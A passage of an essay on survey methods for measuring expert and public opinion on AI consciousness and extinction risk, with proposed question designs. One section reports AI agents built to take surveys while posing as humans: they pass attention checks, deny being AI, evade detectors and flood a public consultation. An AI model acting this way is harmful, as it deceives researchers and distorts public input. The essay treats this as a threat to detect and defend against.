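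Even specialists blur these distinctions when they write up results. Francken and colleagues write in their abstract that most respondents believe machines "could have consciousness", but they write in their results that two-thirds believe "this is or will be the case". The second wording means that machines were already conscious in 2018 or will be in the future, not just that they could be.

Another mistake is to report a median probability as a share of respondents. *AI and Consciousness* cites the survey by Dreksler and colleagues as finding that 25% of AI researchers expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Those figures are the median probabilities researchers gave for 2034 and 2100. If every researcher had put the chance by 2034 at 25%, the median would have been 25%, but none would have thought AI consciousness more likely than not by then. The error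 is small in this case, because the spread of answers implies that between a quarter and a half of the researchers thought it more likely than not by 2034, and between a half and three-quarters by 2100. It could have been much larger if the answers had been less spread out.

### Recruiting people who care about the question

The surveys use different scales, so it helps to convert their results to one measure, the share of people who think conscious AI has at least a 50% chance of ever existing. The published quartiles and the answers about "never" allow this conversion for three groups. The philosophers' and scientists' answers are roughly comparable.

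| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 39% |
| US public, 2024 | Between 50% and 75% |
| Consciousness researchers, 2018–19 (asked whether machines "could" be conscious) | 67% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | At least 75% |
| Digital-minds specialists, 2025 | 88% |

The philosophers' figure would be higher if it included the undecided, just as the figures from percentage scales include anyone who answered exactly 50%. The specialists also answered five years later, after AI had improved enormously. But the order of the groups may also reflect how the organisers recruited them. *2020 PhilPapers survey results* reports that the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, invited all regular faculty at leading departments. The 2020 survey also covered philosophy in general, so hardly anyone would have taken part for the sake of one item about AI. Dreksler and colleagues told AI researchers only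 that the survey was about AI, so interest in consciousness can't have attracted them, though few of those invited replied.

Caviola and Saad, on the other hand, recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks, AI safety and policy organisations and their own contacts, and approached authors who had published on AI welfare. They warn that people who consider digital minds especially likely or important are probably over-represented. The effect of such recruitment is simple to work out. If believers are *k* times as likely as others to take part, then

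odds of belief in the sample = *k* × odds of belief in the profession

If 39% of a profession believe that conscious AI will exist, and believers are five times as likely as others to take part in a survey, they will make up 76% of the sample. To reach 88%, they would have to be more than eleven times as likely to take part. That would be an extraordinary bias in a survey emailed to people at random, but not in a survey of a field that people enter mainly because they think digital minds are coming.

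The forecasts by date offer less support for a large bias among people who chose to work on the subject. The specialists' median for 2100 was 65%, slightly below the AI researchers' 70%. The specialists' stricter definition may have lowered their figure, since a mind had to have roughly human welfare capacity to count. Despite that definition, they gave a higher near-term figure, 4.5% by 2025 compared with the AI researchers' 1% for 2024.

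Other surveys recruit even more openly by interest. The organisers of one survey of "experts' beliefs" posted their call, *AI consciousness and moral status*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, and listed AI suffering and existential risk among its topics. People indifferent to those topics had little reason to respond. *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (2018) recruited 106 experts and 143 non-experts through social media, and warned that such respondents might be unusually sympathetic to the field. Francken and colleagues could partly check for this bias because people who hadn't attended the conference also answered their survey. Attendees and non-attendees gave almost the same average answers across 54 questions, with correlations above 0.9. It therefore seems to matter little which consciousness researchers answer, but the comparison can't show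 what scientists outside the field would say.

### Who is an expert on consciousness?

People usually earn trust as experts by being right about things that others can check, but nobody can check claims about machine consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that people would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience, and the median answer was 60% in both groups. So the typical respondent was forecasting an event that might happen without anyone recognising it.

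Without a track record to judge by, organisers choose experts by their publications, job titles and conference attendance. These measure familiarity with a subject, and the standard can be low. About 39% of the consciousness researchers were graduate students, as were 42% of Dreksler's AI researchers. Caviola and Saad call all 67 participants experts for simplicity, but say that not all specialised in digital minds. Four had ticked "no specific expertise".

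Respondents think the question belongs to several fields. Among the AI researchers, 77% rated the opinions of technical AI experts as very or extremely important for deciding whether an AI has subjective experience, 75% said the same about neuroscientists and psychologists, and 58% said it about philosophers of mind. The public largely agreed, except that 48% rated what the AI says about itself as very or extremely important, compared with 34% of researchers. Since AI researchers themselves value the opinions of other fields, their median answer shouldn't be treated as the view of "the experts".

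Researchers and the public both gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, which raises the question of what the researchers' knowledge adds. If technical knowledge bears on when AI will have subjective experience, people who have it should probably give different dates from people who don't. The match could still be a coincidence, with researchers expecting faster progress but doubting more often that progress produces feeling. They were less likely than the public to think that demanding tasks require subjective experience, but they also gave a lower chance that it would never arise, so their knowledge may have pushed their forecasts in both directions.

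When a question has no recognised authority, people may defer to one another. In an interview for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola, who worked on the Dreksler survey, said he was a social scientist rather than a consciousness expert and usually deferred to the survey's medians, though his own estimates were perhaps slightly lower. That is reasonable for one person, but if respondents to the next survey do the same, their agreement will partly reflect the first survey's results.

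### Surveys as maps of disagreement

The people who run these surveys mostly don't claim to settle whether AI can be conscious. Francken and colleagues say their results "do not reflect the 'truth' about consciousness" and should not be used as evidence in the science. They wanted to show where researchers differ, so that people who use the same word for different things can say what they mean. Dreksler and colleagues likewise think their forecasts are more useful for understanding present attitudes than for predicting technology.

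This is a good defence, because people need to know whether experts disagree. A government deciding whether to protect AI systems would want to know if specialists were united or split, whichever side was right. People are also poor at guessing what others think. In December 2019, *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Pablo, 2019) asked Metaculus users to predict what percentage of philosophers would say that future AI systems are conscious. They forecast 53%, and the result was 39%. AI researchers who gave percentages misjudged their own colleagues by more, guessing that the typical AI researcher would put the chance of conscious AI by 2034 at 50%, twice the actual median. Those who gave years guessed their colleagues' median date almost exactly.

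Disagreement about consciousness extends to humans too. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (2026) asked whether newborn babies are typically conscious, which, as with AI, nobody can check directly. 75% said yes, 9% said no, and 16% chose "agnostic", which the survey offered as an answer. Readers can learn more about the state of opinion from these three figures than from an average probability.

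The defence works less well for surveys that lead with a median. Caviola and Saad put particular emphasis on participants' written reasons and describe their survey as a structured exploration. Yet they also present the forecasts as evidence on how much priority companies and governments should give to preparing for digital minds. That use depends on how accurate the forecasts are, which a description of opinion can't show. The written reasons are more useful here, because a reader can judge an argument about brain simulation without knowing how many of the 67 participants accepted it.

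## How a better survey would be built

Researchers know how to fix, or at least measure, most of the faults in surveys about AI. Pollsters leave remedies out partly because each one costs money, takes up space in the questionnaire or makes the results harder to compare with older ones. They can apply the cheapest remedy before the survey begins.

### Interviews before the survey

In a cognitive interview, a person thinks aloud while answering a draft question and then explains what they took it to mean. For example, an interviewer could read out Quinnipiac's question about AI and human survival, then ask what the person pictured, when they imagined it happening, and how "somewhat concerned" differs from "not so concerned".

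A few interviews are enough to catch a common misreading. About 27% of the people who supported a ban on slaughterhouses later said they hadn't known it would mean no meat. If the Sentience Institute had interviewed ten supporters first, the chance of finding at least one who had misread the question this way would have been 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%. For a misreading that 5% of people share, the chance with ten interviews is 40%.

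Ten interviews can't show how common a misreading is, and people who have to talk through a question may think harder about it than they would in a survey. But a team can run a round of interviews in a few days, rewrite the question and test it again.

### Room for people with no opinion

Leaving out a "don't know" option does the most damage when few people hold the view in question. If a share *g* of respondents have no opinion and choose between two answers at random, and a share *p* of the rest say yes, then

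observed share = (1 − *g*) × *p* + *g* / 2

Suppose that 6% of people think ChatGPT can feel things, 54% think it can't, and 40% have no opinion. If a survey offers only "yes" and "no", and the people with no opinion split evenly between them, 26% of respondents will answer "yes".

Krosnick, who developed the theory of satisficing, has a serious objection to offering a "don't know" option. He and several colleagues studied face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990 and found that the option discouraged people from working out an opinion and shrank the usable sample without improving the quality of the answers. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) report in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* that many pollsters leave the option out for that reason. People can also choose it to avoid revealing an embarrassing view.

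In an online survey, Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans on Prolific about eight political issues and offered a random half of them a "don't know" option. They then asked everyone who gave an opinion how sure they were. The option generally changed the balance of opinion by only one to three points, and it mattered mainly for people who knew little about politics and for low-salience issues. People who gave an opinion despite having the option were surer of it than people who weren't offered the option. This would happen if the option removed guesses, but also if it removed people with real but weak opinions.

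The experiment suggests that offering a "don't know" option makes little difference on abortion and more on the estate tax. One respondent chose "don't know" on the estate tax, was later asked the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". The option would probably make more difference on AI sentience than on abortion, as it seems to on the estate tax.

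A survey can answer much of Krosnick's objection by asking people who choose "don't know" a follow-up question. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* lists reasons other than ignorance for choosing it, including being torn, being neutral and not understanding the question. So a survey could offer "I'm torn" and "I haven't thought about it" separately, ask both groups which way they lean, and ask everyone else how sure they are. People would then save no effort by saying "don't know". This design adds one question for each topic.

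### Asking about the thing itself

Item-specific questions avoid acquiescence because they offer no statement to agree with. Saris, Revilla and colleagues randomly assigned people to agree-disagree or item-specific questions, and repeated questions in different forms to estimate how much of each answer was error. Their paper, *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, found that agree-disagree items produced much lower-quality answers.

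The later evidence for item-specific questions is more mixed than one might expect, according to the University of Wisconsin's survey centre. The centre held cognitive interviews with 64 people, randomly assigned to one format or the other, to find out how they arrived at their answers. Still, item-specific questions make clear what people are rating, and they take no longer to answer.

A pollster who has to keep an agree-disagree item, for example because an older survey used it, should give a random half of the sample the reversed statement. Averaging the share who agree with the original and the share who disagree with the reversal cancels the pull towards agreeing, if that pull is equally strong for both versions. The average is about as precise as the result of asking everyone one version. The main difficulty is writing a natural reversal, since some people will overlook a "not".

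Questions about policy should mention a drawback as well as a benefit. The dispute over slaughterhouses shows that the choice of arguments can bias the result. A careful team would therefore write two or three pairs of arguments, ask people on each side whether their case is put fairly, and assign the pairs to respondents at random. This makes the questions longer, and people who are rushing may skip the arguments.

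A better survey should replace the word "sentient", or at least explain it. It could ask whether ChatGPT can feel pleasure or pain, which leaves respondents less to interpret because it names both a system and a capacity. When Colombatto and colleagues asked about specific mental states, people distinguished feeling from thinking. But a question about pleasure or pain is narrower than one about subjective experience.

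Asking about a specific behaviour may help people who have never considered consciousness in the abstract. A pollster could ask what people think is happening when a chatbot writes "that hurts", and offer the answers "it feels something" and "it produces the words without feeling anything". But the example draws attention to the behaviour most likely to make a chatbot seem conscious, so a random half of the sample should answer without it.

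### Testing scales for small probabilities

College graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples, so any survey that asks for a probability should test its answer format. One option is a logarithmic scale, on which each step is ten times less likely than the last (1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on). Unlike a scale of whole percentages, it lets people answer one in a million.

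Studies of other dangers suggest that the answer format is worth testing, but they don't show which format is best. In a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people sometimes gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies, such as how many slopes in 100, than when they gave a percentage chance. According to the same study, a slider restricted to whole numbers may make low answers difficult to give, especially on a phone. Beuer-Krüssel and Krumpal, in *The Impact of Frequency Formats on the Measurement of Subjective Probability*, found that people judged rare events with less bias when the frequency format included base rates, meaning how often such events happen, but human extinction has no base rate.

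A survey meant to predict whether people will act on the risk should keep a verbal question, because numbers may not be the best guide to behaviour. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites research on flu vaccination in which a question with verbal answers predicted behaviour better than a percentage scale. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* found seven-point rating scales as reliable as a scale from 0 to 100.

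A good test would randomly assign respondents to one of three answer formats. One group types a percentage and may use decimals, another picks from a ladder of odds, and the last picks from the same ladder written as percentages (10%, 1%, 0.1%). If the two ladders produce similar answers, and both are far below the typed ones, the ladder's steps matter more than the use of odds. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* used a similar design to study how people read risks, pairing each of two number formats (percentages or frequencies) with each of two scales (linear or logarithmic).

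The test would show how much the format changes the answers, but not which format is more accurate. To find that out, researchers could ask respondents to use the same format to estimate something with a known frequency, such as the chance that a randomly chosen American will die in a road accident this year. If people overstate that chance a hundredfold when typing percentages but threefold when using odds, the odds ladder deserves more trust for small probabilities in general. It might still mislead on extinction, because people have heard of road accidents but have no past case of human extinction to draw on.

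### Checking that the numbers fit together

A survey can ask each person pairs of related questions and count how many people give inconsistent answers. For example, extinction caused by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, and the chance that humanity dies out by 2100 and the chance that it survives must add up to 100%.

However, answering one question changes how people answer the next. Someone who has just given 5% for AI may raise their figure for all causes to look consistent. Researchers can solve this by randomising which question comes first. They can then compare the two groups' first answers, which the other question hasn't influenced, and check each person's pair of answers to count individual contradictions. They can also point out a contradiction and let the person revise either number. The person's choice suggests which number they had thought about less.

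A survey can easily check complements between groups by asking half of the sample for the chance of extinction and the other half for the chance of survival. If the median answers are 5% and 85%, they add up to only 90%, and the missing ten points are a framing effect. But people can pass these checks without having any opinion. Someone who writes 50% for everything gives complements that add up to 100% and never rates a narrower event as more likely than a broader one.

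Resolvable questions, whose answers will be known within months, test whether respondents are calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu report in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that forecasting skill is a stable trait and that past accuracy helps identify skilled forecasters.

General questions about elections and prices may reveal little about a person's judgement of AI. Morris says one aim of the Forecasting Research Institute's next tournament is better early warning indicators. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute also experimented with "conditional trees", a method for finding short-run questions whose answers would be most informative about a distant risk. It used AI risk as the case study.

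Even good resolvable questions are a weak test of very small probabilities. Suppose respondents give a 1% chance to each of 20 unrelated events. If they are right, there is an 82% chance that none will happen. If the true chance of each is 0.1%, there is a 98% chance that none will. So if none happens, researchers can hardly tell whether 1% or 0.1% was right, and they would need hundreds of questions to find out. Short-run questions are therefore best for finding people who are badly overconfident, or who use 50% to mean they have no idea.

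### Asking the same people twice

The best way to test whether answers about AI reflect opinions is to ask the same people the same question again after a few weeks. Researchers can then calculate the test-retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and about 0 if the first answers don't predict the second.

In Converse's model, where some people have fixed opinions and the rest toss a coin, the correlation equals the share with fixed opinions, provided that those opinions are evenly divided. His typical question, on which 65% of people took the same side twice, would have a correlation of 0.3. When the correlation is low, a person's answer is a poor predictor of their answer next month. Low reliability also weakens the measured correlation with any other trait. With a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 with education will appear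 as about 0.27 (0.5 × √0.3).

When an answer is rare, counting how many people repeat their answer is misleading. If everyone answers at random, with a 17% chance of saying that some AI is sentient, 72% will still give the same answer twice, because most will say no both times. Researchers should instead look at how many of those who said yes say it again. The table applies this to an observed 17%, with "no" and "not sure" combined into one answer. This assumes that mistakes are equally common in both directions and independent in the two interviews, and that nobody changes their mind.

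| Error rate in each direction | True share | People who said yes and would say it again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 100% |
| 5% | 13% | 72% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 15% | 3% | 25% |
| 17% | 0% | 17% |

The differences are large enough to detect. If 1,000 people answer twice and 170 of them say yes the first time, the share of those 170 who say yes again has a margin of error of at most 7.5 points. One re-interview could therefore provide strong evidence about whether a figure like 17% mostly reflects real belief or mistaken answers.

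A low value still doesn't prove that people have no opinion. As Zaller and Feldman argued, a person may hold reasons on both sides and think of different ones each time they are asked. The questions about certainty and leaning help identify these people, who should report that they are torn. A high value doesn't prove much either, because someone who takes "sentient" to mean "clever" will probably interpret it the same way next month.

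The interval between interviews needs to be chosen carefully, because after two days people may remember their answers, and after six months they may have changed their minds, particularly about AI. A third interview lets researchers separate real change from random answering, as Converse did. The main drawback is that people drop out. Zaller and Feldman lost about a fifth of their respondents in a month, and those who stay may be more conscientious, which would make opinion look steadier than it is.

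### A law that does not exist

Adding a made-up item is a cheaper way to look for non-attitudes. A survey on AI could ask whether people support or oppose an "AI Affairs Act", in the same format and with the same no-opinion options as its questions about sentience. The title must not resemble that of a real bill, and it should be dull, because people shown an "AI Safety Act" would sensibly answer according to what they think of safety.

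If 25% of respondents take a side on the invented law and 85% take a side on whether ChatGPT can feel, checking whether the two groups overlap is more informative than subtracting one figure from the other. Subtraction would be wrong because someone may guess about the law and still have a firm view on chatbots. If removing everyone who took a side on the invented law cuts the share who think ChatGPT can feel from 12% to 6%, then half of that result came from people who will give an opinion on a law that does not exist.

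If a survey asks whether an invented chatbot can feel, only a "yes" is suspicious, because someone who believes that no program can feel anything can reasonably say no about a chatbot they have never heard of. An easier check is to list the invented chatbot among real ones and ask which ones people have used. Either way, the researchers should tell people at the end of the survey that the chatbot was invented.

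Pew Research Center tried this kind of item in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 Americans from an opt-in panel. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions.

### Reaching real people

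Random sampling is the best protection against people who sign up under false pretences, because nobody can volunteer for the sample. But it is expensive, so many surveys on AI will keep using opt-in panels. Mercer compared three ways of cleaning up an opt-in sample.

| Screening method | Removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average advantage of being listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
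| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions, such as Fizzypress | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| A commercial prescreening service | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Matching names to the voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Trap questions did about as well as the commercial service while excluding far fewer people. Matching names to records of registered voters made the data worse, mainly because it excluded honest people who didn't want to give their name and address.

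Even the best method left some of the problem in place, and cleaning the data exposed another fault. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied in the sample's reported 2024 votes, which was close to the actual result. Screening with trap questions gave Harris, who lost the election, a three-point lead. Bogus respondents had tended to say they voted for the winner, which had hidden the genuine respondents' lean towards Harris.

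Bogus respondents also disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. If an opt-in poll finds that young adults are especially likely to think AI is sentient, the result may come from people who misreported both their age and their beliefs.

### AI programs that answer surveys

A newer worry is that some respondents are AI programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that took surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. It simulated a person of a given age, education and income, kept a record of its earlier answers, moved the mouse like a human, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It never answered that it had visited the moon, so questions like Pew's would not have caught it.

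Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. Fake respondents can also distort estimates of rare opinions. If 170 people in a sample of 1,000 say that some AI is sentient, adding 38 fake respondents who all say yes would raise the result from 17% to 20%.

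Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey after a person gives it the link, not that it can join a panel and keep taking surveys on its own. They distinguish both cases from a person who uses a chatbot to help with some answers. To stay in a panel, a program would also have to build up a credible history while the company checked its device and compared its behaviour with everyone else's. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their letter.

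Measurements so far suggest that few survey responses come from AI programs. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood points out that outsiders cannot test it. In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. With only 124 people, though, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so the responses it flagged from the twelve companies might all have come from humans.

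At a rate of 1%, AI programs would affect survey results far less than a change of wording would. The study's lead author considers the quality of data from human respondents the bigger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in which people swap tips on getting into surveys and sell one another accounts.

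The rate may not stay low. In September 2026, *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) ran survey-taking programs 40 times in each configuration through a questionnaire with eighteen checks. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors easily spot text from a chatbot used naively, but do little better than chance against programs that take on a full persona. Combining several clues from a respondent's behaviour worked better than any existing detector. Sarwar (2026) reports in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* that automated responses have already flooded a British public consultation on disposable vapes.

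Simple defences still work, but mainly against people who paste in a chatbot's answers and programs that have not been told to lie. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that recording when people copy and paste is a fairly reliable way to detect AI use, while asking them not to use AI had less effect. Programs often admitted to being AI when asked, but Westwood's program, which was instructed to pass as human, denied it every time. Inviting people at random by post or telephone is safer against more deliberate deception, and Westwood thinks this method is probably immune.

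Surveys on AI sentience have a particular reason to guard against responses generated by AI, because a program that answers as itself, even briefly, may repeat whatever its developer trained it to say about its own feelings.

Some companies sell samples made up entirely of AI-generated respondents. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Aaron Smith (2026) reports Pew's finding that these samples exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. They are no substitute for human respondents in surveys about AI sentience and AI risk, which need to measure people's doubts and disagreements.

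### Answers after briefing and discussion

If most people have never thought about AI sentience, researchers could give them time to do so through a deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin devised in 1988. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups, and survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without the discussion. Fishkin told democracy.community that being one voice among ten, instead of one among millions, gives people a reason to inform themselves. The software on one online platform limits speakers to 45 seconds at a time and prompts quiet participants to speak.

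Several deliberative polls have dealt with AI. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. In another experiment, described in CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, people became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about particular uses. CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers a multinational event that Stanford ran with Meta on the subject of chatbots.

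Participants may resemble the public when they arrive, but by the end they know things that the public doesn't. Their final answers therefore estimate what people would think if everyone had the same briefing and discussion, which is useful for designing a law but not for predicting an election. The estimate is also imprecise, since a random sample of 202 people would have a margin of error of about 7 points, and it may be skewed, since people who give up a day to discuss AI may not be typical.

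The briefing can influence answers just as question wording can. An hour of hearing Nate Soares and a sceptic raised a Harvard audience's estimates of the risk of extinction, and a different pair of speakers might have lowered them. Experts disagree about the basics of both sentience and extinction, so no single briefing can be neutral. Organisers could commission two, one from people who take the possibility seriously and one from people who don't, and randomly vary which one participants read first. If both groups end up with similar opinions, the discussion probably mattered more than the briefing.

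Software can make deliberative events cheaper and larger, but Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions aren't yet able to govern deliberation that relies on AI. Using an AI system to moderate a debate about whether AI systems have feelings would need particular care.

### A model set of questions

The following eight questions could go to about 2,000 people as part of a longer survey. Questions 2 and 3 form a block on sentience, questions 4 to 6 form a block on extinction, and the two blocks appear in random order. People can answer "I'm torn" or "I haven't thought about it" to questions 2, 6 and 7.

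1. "What, if anything, do you think could cause all humans to die out in the next 100 years? Please name as many things as you like." Respondents type their answers before anything in the survey has mentioned AI.
2. "ChatGPT is a computer program that holds conversations in writing. Do you think it can feel anything, such as pleasure or pain, or can it feel nothing?" A random half read instead: "Do you think it is sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences, or is it not sentient?" The order of the two answers is random.
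3. To those who chose a side: "How sure are you?", with answers from "very sure" to "just guessing". To everyone else: "Which way do you lean, if either?"
4. "What is the chance that AI will cause every human being to die before the year 2100?" Random thirds type a percentage, choose from a ladder of odds, or choose from the same ladder in percentages. All may answer "impossible" or "I have no idea".
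5. "What is the chance that every human being will die before the year 2100 from any cause, including AI?" The format is the same as in question 4, and a random half answer this question first.
6. "Which is closer to your view: reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, or it should not be?" One random third get this version. Another third say whether they agree or disagree that it should be a global priority, and the rest say whether they agree or disagree that it should not be.
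7. "Do you support or oppose the AI Affairs Act?" There is no such act, and the last screen of the survey says so.
8. "What is the chance that Congress will pass a law in the next six months requiring government approval before companies release new AI systems?" Respondents use their format from question 4.

Before question 4, respondents need a short explanation of probabilities. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* has a good one, which explains that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. Survey designers should add a sentence asking respondents who have no idea to say so instead of choosing 50%.

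About half of the sample would answer the same versions of questions 2, 4 and 6 again a month later. Because the computer assigns the versions of each question independently, every experiment uses the whole sample. Comparing two halves of 1,000 people each can reveal a difference of about 4 points, and comparing one third of the sample with another can reveal a difference of about 5.

The set has weaknesses too. Question 1 mentions extinction, which may affect everyone's answers about ChatGPT. "Feel anything" may make some people think of touch. Question 8 is a single forecast, so it provides almost no information about an individual. Its main purpose is to show whether the three formats produce different answers about an ordinary event. Interviews would no doubt reveal other problems.

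### Reporting a range

A pollster who asks several versions of a question can report a range instead of treating one number as the result. Suppose that in question 6, 54% choose "should be" when they see both options, 60% agree with the statement and 51% reject its reversal. The pollster could accurately report that between 51% and 60% of Americans think the risk should be a global priority, depending on how pollsters ask. The more useful finding is that a majority held this view in every version.

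The range should cover only questions that mean the same thing. Combining ratings of concern with estimates of likelihood would make a difference in substance look like a framing effect. Some of the range will also be due to chance. Even if wording had no effect, the highest and lowest results from three groups of 667 respondents would differ by about 3 percentage points on average.

A dishonest pollster could widen the range of results by including a silly version of the question, or narrow it by testing two versions that hardly differ. This is harder if the pollster chooses the versions in advance, publishes them and reports the result for each. Editors will still prefer one number, and if they insist, the pollster can give them the result from the version it named beforehand as the main one, with the range in the next sentence.

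### Keeping the trend line

The strongest argument against changing any of these questions is that it would interrupt the trend data. If the Sentience Institute replaced its wording all at once, it could no longer compare new answers with five years of earlier ones.

A repeated survey can introduce a new question without ending the old series. In each wave, a random quarter of the sample could get the old question while the rest get the new one. The old series would continue with a larger margin of error (about 3 points for a result of 17% among 500 people), and from the first wave, comparing the two groups would directly measure how much the wording matters.

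One wave of overlap isn't enough to show how answers to the old and new questions relate. Suppose the old question gives 17% and the new one 10% in the first year, and the new one gives 14% two years later. The old question would then give 21% if its wording always adds 7 points, or about 24% if it always multiplies the result by 1.7. The institute has to ask both questions again to find out which rule holds, or whether the gap has changed because people have come to understand the old word differently.

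AI Impacts has come closest to this practice. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on its first survey, pilot studies had already shown that respondents give different forecasts when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. AI Impacts has kept both formats in later surveys, so it can compare answers to the same format from one survey to the next.
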